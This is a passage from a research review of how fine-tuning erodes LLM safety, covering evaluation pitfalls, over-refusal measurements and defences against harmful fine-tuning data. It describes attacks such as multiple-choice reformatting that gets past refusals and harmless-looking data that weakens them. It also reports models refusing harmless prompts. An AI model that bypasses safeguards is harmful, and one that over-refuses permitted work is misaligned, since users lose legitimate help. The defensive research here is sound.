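Fine-tuning on ARC or BoolQ trains a model to answer with a single letter or word, and some models began to answer everything that way. One Llama-8B checkpoint trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying evidence of a murder. Such an answer gives the user no help, but Llama Guard labelled many one-character replies unsafe, probably because its training data contained nothing like them.

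This fault can produce very large errors. In the most accurate plain LoRA checkpoints on ARC, 48.7% of Qwen-4B's replies and 35.8% of Qwen-8B's were harmful. SafeLoRA reduced these rates to 5.8% and 18.6%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA also reduced the incoherence, so part of the apparent safety gain probably comes from the models writing sentences again, which is a real improvement in general ability rather than safety. The last column of the first table, which leaves out ARC and BoolQ, may therefore be the most trustworthy.

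They recommend measuring *perplexity*, which is how surprising a text is to a language model (here the small model GPT-2), alongside safety. Incoherent text usually has high perplexity. As perplexity rose, so did the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the task. A model that can only pick a letter might still pick the dangerous option, and they cite work in which multiple-choice versions of harmful requests got past models' refusals.

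Judges can also disagree about coherent replies. To test this, Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, which has ordinary text answers, and compared Llama Guard with the judge from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Llama Guard measures harmful content, while the SORRY-Bench judge measures compliance. Compliance was generally more common than harm, so the models often complied in replies that Llama Guard did not flag as harmful. The two scores agreed more closely for larger models. For Llama-1B, harmful replies often became rarer between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose.

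*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives an example of this difference. When asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, a fine-tuned Llama model offered a mild remark about the economy and a fine-tuned Mistral model produced a list of abuse. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both as compliance, but a separate toxicity classifier scored them 0.04 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

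### A verdict that changes with the benchmark

The 1,840 questions come from four sets, and the choice of set can reverse a conclusion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-8B gave far fewer harmful replies than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on 500 requests from the BeaverTails collection. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose those 500 because they were unambiguously harmful, whereas SORRY-Bench also includes requests for things like unqualified medical advice. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model more careful with borderline topics and less careful with plainly dangerous ones, though the sets also differ in other ways.

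Pooling the questions hides this reversal because 1,200 of the 1,840 come from BeaverTails, so the overall score mostly reflects how a model does on that collection. With the same model, a team could have reported joint improvement if it had used only SORRY-Bench, or the usual trade-off if it had used only the 500 BeaverTails requests.

### How much chance affects a safety score

Fraser and colleagues asked how much a safety score varies when nothing important changes. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and on an Alpaca sample of the same size. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples, and tested every checkpoint on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests.

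Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case, by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly complied with from 73% to 82% of the requests across five runs with different seeds. That range suggests a standard deviation of about four points. If that were typical, two methods with one run each would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be clearly more than luck. With five runs each, five points would be enough.

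Results also depend on sampling settings such as *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, it always chooses the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance for the fine-tuned Llama models but had no visible effect on the Mistral ones. The ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team with a single Llama run could have concluded the opposite. Asking the same model the same questions again also changed its score, more so after fine-tuning than before.

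The content of the training answers had a much larger effect than any of this. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, compliance stayed far lower than with the original answers, and one pass over the Dolly version made the model slightly safer. This fits the evidence that models forget less when trained on their own answers.

The two Canadian studies' results on longer training seem to conflict. Fraser and colleagues found that compliance rose or stayed level over five passes. In the later study, harmful replies usually rose in the first pass or two and then fell, and by the end both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as the originals. The choice of judge may explain some of the difference. Both teams used the same 1-billion-parameter Llama, and its compliance rose with longer training in both studies, while only its Llama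 Guard ratings improved.

This much noise might account for ASCENT's small leads in utility over other methods, but it wouldn't account for its large safety gains. Qi and colleagues drew their training and test examples with one fixed seed and don't report how much their results vary across repeated runs.

### Over-refusal after safety-preserving fine-tuning

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts in *XSTest*, so their nine successes for SafeLoRA could include models that had become overcautious. Testing for this would have required both safe prompts and a judge that recognises refusals. Their judge, Llama Guard, correctly labels a refusal of a harmless request as safe because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, the refusal contains nothing harmful.

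Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, provide some of the best measurements of over-refusal. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: generating code, summarising German news and answering science questions. To each task's 5,000 examples they added 500 safety examples, of which 350 paired harmful requests with refusals and 150 paired alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers. The training loss was

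$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{match}}$$

Here $L_{\text{answers}}$ trains the model to give the supplied answers to the safety examples, and $L_{\text{match}}$ penalises any change from the original model's raw output scores on those examples. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training. The table shows averages over three task orders. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts that the model refused on XSTest and on the more difficult OR-Bench-Hard.

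| Model and training | ASR | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, plain | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, plain | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama, supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
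| Llama, matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Task scores and ASR alone would not reveal the increase in refusals of harmless prompts in the third row. Training on supplied answers cut Mistral's ASR from 52.1% to 1.0% and raised its code generation score from 9.8 to 53.2, about the same score as under plain fine-tuning. But the model also refused two thirds of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, five times as many as before.

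To see whether a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, we can subtract its over-refusal rate from the share of harmful requests it resists:

$$D = (1 - \mathrm{ASR}) - \text{over-refusal rate}$$

A perfect model has $D = 1$, and one that treats harmful and harmless requests alike has $D = 0$. With OR-Bench-Hard as the harmless set, training on supplied answers left Mistral's $D$ almost unchanged (0.35 before, 0.33 after), so the model lost about as much on harmless requests as it gained on harmful ones. With XSTest, $D$ rose from 0.43 to 0.71. The model seems to have learned to separate clear cases better, but it now refuses most hard ones.

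Matching the original model's outputs, the gentler option, kept both of Llama's kinds of refusal close to where they started. ASR was slightly lower than the original's on all four sets of harmful requests that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried, but the differences were about one point or less, so they are better evidence that safety was preserved than that it improved. Combining the two signals gave Llama a larger safety gain. Refusals stayed level on OR-Bench-Hard but doubled on XSTest, so whether that gain reduced helpfulness depends on the test.

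SafeLoRA showed a similar trade-off. On Llama, it cut the ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both scores moved a little over halfway back to the original model's, which is consistent with viewing SafeLoRA as a kind of partial merging. The original Llama refused even more OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so SafeLoRA's refusal rate is worse only in comparison with plain fine-tuning. On Mistral, the same threshold left the model slightly less safe than plain fine-tuning did.

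The order of the tasks also made a large difference. Under plain fine-tuning, Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six orders. When science questions came first, they raised ASR to only 10.4%, but when they came last, ASR averaged 47.7%. A result from a single task may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves if it has already been through other training.

Other studies agree that added safety data can cause over-refusal, though how much depends on the method. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on three tasks, with some harmful examples in the training data. After plain fine-tuning, the model refused about 1% of harmless prompts, averaged over three over-refusal benchmarks, but complied with most harmful requests. Two methods that reuse safety examples during training brought the attack success rate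 below 7%, but the resulting models refused between 8.5% and 23.5% of harmless prompts. A third method, Learning without Forgetting, uses no safety examples and keeps the model's internal representations of the task data close to their original values. It gave a similar attack success rate with at most 3.0% of harmless prompts refused, though task performance fell by up to two points. The paper doesn't report over-refusal before fine-tuning, so these results allow comparison between methods but not with the original model.

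*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* includes a control that helps identify why models refuse more harmless prompts after safety fine-tuning. Before this training, its 8-billion-parameter model refused 20% to 22% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Training on refusals alone raised that rate by more than 50 percentage points, whereas control training without the adversarial safety data raised it by only eight to ten. A 3-billion-parameter model refused 90% to 94% of these prompts after training on refusals, so small models may be especially prone to refusing harmless prompts.

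### What else papers on new methods leave out

The next largest gap is in testing general helpfulness, and the ARC models that answered in single letters show why this matters. Some papers do test it. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measures how well models follow general instructions, as well as task accuracy and safety. Many others, including the ASCENT paper, don't test general helpfulness.

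Papers often run baselines at a single fixed setting, although the setting can decide the result. A paper that tunes its own method but leaves the baselines at their default settings can easily overstate its advantage. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised SafeLoRA's threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 for Mistral on one task order, the attack success rate fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, slightly below the original model's. They didn't measure task performance after the correction, so the stronger setting may have erased much of what the model had learned.

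In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe more than thirty repair methods, each typically tested on a different damaged model, with a different judge and against different competing methods. Their software library runs many of these methods under one protocol. It averages refusal rates over seven sets of harmful prompts and reports over-refusal separately, so a model can't raise its safety score by refusing harmless requests. A shared protocol would remove many of the differences that make current results hard to compare, though it won't show which method is best for every model.

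The limited range of model sizes tested is harder to fix. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the models most people use. The single-example repair of GPT-4.1 is an exception, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give outsiders access to the weights, so they can't test methods such as ASCENT or SafeLoRA on that model. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and got very different results from those for open models. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after training, which would make it hard to tell what effect fine-tuning had.

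### What a fair test would include

A convincing claim of joint improvement needs four comparisons with the original model. Utility should be higher and the ASR lower, while over-refusal and general helpfulness should be no worse, apart from a small margin that the researchers fix in advance. The design matters as much as the list of scores:

- The original model should get a good prompt and a few worked examples, and the scoring script should accept any clear answer. Otherwise a gain in formatting can pass for a gain in skill.
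- Every method, including plain fine-tuning, should get the same number of attempts at finding good settings. Researchers should choose checkpoints on one set of task and safety questions and report results on another.
- Safety tests should include plain requests and attacks adapted to each model, with separate results for each benchmark. At least one judge should have played no part in training, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.
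- Over-refusal tests should cover both easy and hard harmless prompts, since XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard can give different answers.
- A check for coherence should accompany every safety score, especially when the task requires very short answers.
- Each result should come from several training runs, at the temperatures that users are likely to choose.

The number of test prompts limits how small a difference a study can detect. Suppose the true ASR falls from 25% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a simple comparison needs about 1,100 prompts for each model. With 200 prompts for each, the drop would have to be about 12 points for the same chance of detection. Testing both models on the same prompts and comparing their replies prompt by prompt usually reduces the number needed. A test of 200 prompts, like the one in the ASCENT experiments, is too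 small to confirm the slight differences between many other methods and the original model.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado come closer to this design than most. They compared task performance, attack success rate and over-refusal with those of the original model, varied the order of the tasks and repeated one order with three seeds. They didn't test general helpfulness or adaptive attacks, and their largest model had 9 billion parameters.

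## Fine-tuning on data that contain harmful examples

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can't assume that their data are harmless. A customer's file may pair harmful requests with compliant answers, by accident or on purpose, and a model that fits the whole file well has learned to comply. If a share $p$ of the examples is harmful, plain fine-tuning minimises

$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$$

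Only the first term measures anything the company wants the model to learn, so a defence has to reject part of the training signal. This is not necessary when all the data are harmless.

Even a small share of harmful examples can make fine-tuning reduce safety. Suppose a step on an average task example raises the safety score by 0.1 and a step on an average harmful example lowers it by 4. With 5% harmful data, the predicted change is $0.95 \times 0.1 - 0.05 \times 4 = -0.105$, so the model becomes less safe from the first step, even without curvature effects. Harmful examples may well have such a disproportionate effect, because a safety-trained model assigns low probability to compliant answers, and improbable answers tend to produce large gradients.

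Safety and utility can still improve together, because the task prompts and the harmful prompts usually differ. The difficulty is to learn from the task examples without learning from the harmful ones.

### The best defence depends on the harmful share

*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) compares plain LoRA with two defences, Vaccine and Lisa, when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven tasks with 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that refusals better survive later fine-tuning. Lisa alternates between task data and safety examples during fine-tuning, and penalises large weight changes in either phase.

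Lisa was the least safe of the three methods on harmless data, where its attack success rate (ASR) reached 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine. With 30% harmful examples added to Alpaca, Lisa was the safest, with an ASR of 18.6% compared with 38.5% for both other methods. A provider whose customers mostly upload harmless data could therefore make its models less safe by adopting Lisa.

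The reversal is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because some of the published ranges don't agree with each other. Hossain and colleagues measured utility only with MMLU and MT-Bench, and the scores hardly changed. Without task accuracy, we can't tell whether Lisa reduced learning from the harmful examples in particular or from all the examples.

### Limiting how many safe replies get worse

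A defence that controls average safety can hide serious failures. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of 90 safe replies by 0.1 and lowers that of 10 others by 0.9. The average change is zero, but the model may now comply with ten harmful requests. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of replies that get worse instead. For each safety prompt $x_i$ with safe reply $y_i$, they calculate the loss relative to the starting model $\theta_0$ and require that few losses exceed a threshold:

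$$\Delta_i = \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta_0) - \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > \tau] \le \alpha$$

This is a *chance constraint*, a limit on how often something bad may happen. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of the safe replies may lose more than about a tenth of their probability.

A count has no useful gradient, so the method replaces each indicator with an upper bound, $\max(1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1),\ 0)$. This simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$, and the condition becomes

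$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i, 0) \le 0.005$$

In practice, the method still limits an average, but gains on some prompts can no longer offset losses on others. The new condition is also much stricter, since the average in the example above is 0.09, or 18 times the limit. At each step, the method finds the direction closest to the task step that should keep the model within the limit. It uses the task step unchanged while the model has enough room under the limit, and otherwise adjusts the step to keep the model within the limit or bring it back.

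Entesari and Fazlyab first gave three models extra safety training on 5,000 BeaverTails replies labelled safe. They then fine-tuned each model with three random seeds for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows the share of harmful replies, then accuracy, for school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Model or method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 43.0%, 28.0% | 43.4%, 38.0% | 55.3%, 18.5% |
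| After extra safety training | 35.0%, 17.0% | 54.6%, 25.0% | 78.6%, 17.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7%, 63.3% | 68.1%, 30.0% | 89.4%, 35.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8%, 13.5% | 50.1%, 25.8% | 77.8%, 17.3% |
| AsFT | 34.8%, 13.8% | 52.9%, 23.5% | 79.6%, 20.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5%, 54.2% | 61.3%, 31.7% | 82.4%, 35.8% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0%, 26.7% | 54.8%, 32.5% | 79.4%, 26.8% |

The chance constraint kept the rate of harmful replies within about a point of its level after the extra safety training, and accuracy in mathematics rose by 7.5 to 9.7 points. SafeLoRA and AsFT kept the models about as safe, but the models learned almost no mathematics. With SafeGrad, two of the three models learned at least as much as with plain fine-tuning, but all three became less safe. On the easier tasks of sentiment and news classification, the chance constraint kept harm at about the same level, with accuracy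 above 90% for every model.

The conclusion depends heavily on which model counts as the original. The extra safety training made two of the three models less safe, which fits *DataRx*'s finding that more BeaverTails examples can do harm. The chance-constrained 9B and Llama models gave far more harmful replies than the released models, so they don't meet the second standard.

The accuracy gains are also uncertain. For the 4B model, accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 11 points, which is more than the gain from the chance constraint. The released Llama model's accuracy of 18.5% is far below other measurements of the same model, so some of the gain probably comes from changes in answer format, as it may have in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

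SafeGrad compares much better with the chance constraint when less of the data is harmful. With 5% harmful examples, the 4B model gave harmful replies 41.5% of the time and scored 62.3% in mathematics under SafeGrad, compared with 38.6% and 39.5% under the chance constraint. Most developers would probably accept three more points of harmful replies for 23 points of accuracy. With half the data harmful, the difference in harmful replies was 13.5 points.

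The rate of harmful replies after fine-tuning also depended on the starting model. *Antibody*, a defence that changes both safety training and fine-tuning, cut the 9B model's rate to 22.4% before any training on task data. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from that model and applied their constraint, the rate after mathematics training was 34.1% instead of 54.8%. But the rise from 22.4% shows that keeping a fixed set of safe replies probable doesn't fully preserve safety on new prompts.

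### Removing the harmful examples

A provider can also try to find the harmful examples and drop them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each training example $x$ by its predicted effect on safety:

$$h(x) = \big\langle g\big(\nabla L(\theta_0; x)\big),\ \nabla S(\theta_0) \big\rangle$$

Here $g$ is the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient. Training moves against the loss gradient, so a positive score predicts a loss of safety. The safety score $S$ measures how strongly the model prefers "I", as in "I can't", to "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful prompt. One prompt is enough in practice, since scores from a single prompt correlated at 0.92 with averages over nine others.

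The provider first fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests it. If it fails, GradShield scores the examples, looks for a separate group with high scores, removes that group and trains again. Scoring takes about as long as one pass over the data.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 examples from one of three harmful sets. One set was openly harmful, another contained milder toxic conversations, and the third looked harmless but weakened refusals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful prompts.

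| Method | Openly harmful | Milder | Harmless-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Llama Guard as a data filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| SafeInstr (adds safety examples) | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| SafeLoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

The kind of harmful data matters as well as its share. A content filter removed most of the danger when the text was openly harmful, but much less of it when the text looked harmless. GradShield kept safety at about the original level in all three cases. Summary scores were between 51% and 54% for every method, up from 34% for the original model. The original model's attack success rate was so low that these tests couldn't have shown a convincing gain in safety.

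GradShield needed more rounds of removal as the harmful share of the data rose. With half the data harmful, one round left an ASR of 26% and a second cut it to 1%. With 90% harmful data, two rounds still left an ASR of 25%. The summary score was still 51% in that case, although only 100 of the 1,000 examples were summaries. This task is evidently easy to learn, so discarding good examples by mistake might hurt performance more on a harder one. GradShield also needs a safe starting model. When Hu and colleagues calculated scores with a model that had already been trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated good examples from harmful ones.

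SafeLoRA failed here, whereas in Entesari and Fazlyab's tests it kept models very safe but they learned poorly. In the TRACE comparison, SafeLoRA and Safe Delta also corrected too little in some cases and too much in others.

### Correcting each step with chosen safety examples

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, keep all the data and correct the weights after each task step. They calculate the loss $\ell$ on a safe reply to a harmful prompt. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, they move the weights against its gradient $g_\ell$:

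$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \min\!\left(\frac{\ell - \tau}{\lVert g_\ell\rVert^2},\ \eta\right) g_\ell$$

Without the cap $\eta$, this step would bring the predicted loss down to exactly $\tau$. But with the experiments' settings of $\tau = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.00005$, the cap would apply at a loss of 0.5 unless the gradient's norm exceeded about 77. SPARD therefore probably works mostly by taking ordinary training steps on safety examples and skipping those the model already handles well. Removing the cap lowered the average ASR for Qwen2.5-7B from 9.5% to 5.0% but also reduced mathematics accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%.

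SPARD also selects safety examples, which make up 3% of the training data, that resemble the customer's data but differ from one another. The average ASR was 15.9% with random examples, 16.5% with the most similar ones, and 9.5% with examples chosen for both similarity and variety. Hsiung and colleagues found that safety training lasts longer when its examples don't resemble the later task. The two results are compatible because SPARD's examples can directly counter harmful examples in the same file.

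In the main tests, Chen and colleagues added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. Each cell gives the average ASR over four versions of the harmful data, then accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.0%, 77.7% | 30.6%, 62.3% | 19.0%, 77.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.9%, 86.8% | 91.4%, 72.3% | 40.3%, 83.7% |
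| SafeInstr | 73.6%, 86.3% | 82.0%, 72.2% | 41.7%, 84.2% |
| Lisa | 19.1%, 78.5% | 24.2%, 65.0% | 18.8%, 78.9% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2%, 85.7% | 71.8%, 64.3% | 20.6%, 83.3% |
| SPARD | 9.5%, 85.8% | 12.1%, 71.2% | 14.5%, 83.3% |

Models fine-tuned with SPARD beat the original model on both scores in all three cases, even though the training data contained harmful examples. Lisa kept the models about as safe as before or safer, but they learned little of either task. This supports the suspicion that Lisa limits what models learn from harmful data partly by limiting what they learn from any data.

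SPARD improved safety on average, but not on every set of test prompts. For Qwen fine-tuned on mathematics, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 25.8% to 10.0% on one version of the BeaverTails prompts and from 36.1% to 12.6% on another. It stayed at 7.9% on one version of a second collection and rose from 6.5% to 7.3% on the other. The harmful examples, safety examples and test prompts also came from the same collections, so SPARD would probably work less well for a provider facing unfamiliar harmful data.

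### Protection built into a released model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it without any of these methods, so developers of open models have to build protection in before release. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same stress test on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each model and each type of modification, they tried many settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's general knowledge score by no more than 10%. They rated harmful replies from 0 to 1 by how complete and useful the answers were.

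Every model scored above 0.74 in its worst case. The TAR defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Seven defences the team applied itself also failed to resist the full test while preserving ability.

Some defences did better in a milder test with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for the Llama-3-8B base model. Built-in protection may help against slight contamination, but these results give little reason to rely on it against a determined attacker. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, Booster and Vaccine left the 4B model less safe than plain fine-tuning did at every share of harmful data tested, from 5% to 50%.

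### What carries over from harmless data

Rankings of methods don't carry over reliably between settings, as Lisa and SafeGrad show. The finding that a few added refusals are enough doesn't carry over reliably either. SafeInstr still had an attack success rate of 93% on one harmful dataset, even with as many safety examples as harmful ones.

Screening the data, by contrast, works well when a distinct group of examples causes the damage. But Guo and colleagues found that even carefully chosen harmless examples could make a model stop refusing harmful requests when they trained all its weights. If GradShield finds no distinct group, it removes only examples that score more than two standard deviations above the average, which would probably do little when the damage is spread across the data like this.

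Zhang and colleagues found that GuardSpace kept harmful replies rare both with harmless fine-tuning data and when up to 20% of the data were harmful. Qi and colleagues tested ASCENT only on harmless data, so their results don't show whether it works when the data contain harmful examples.

Safety and helpfulness can also improve together when the fine-tuning data contain harmful examples, at least on SPARD's tests. Models still need to be checked for over-refusal, but the main results of all five studies don't include this check. It matters particularly for SPARD, because training on safe replies to harmful prompts can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts.
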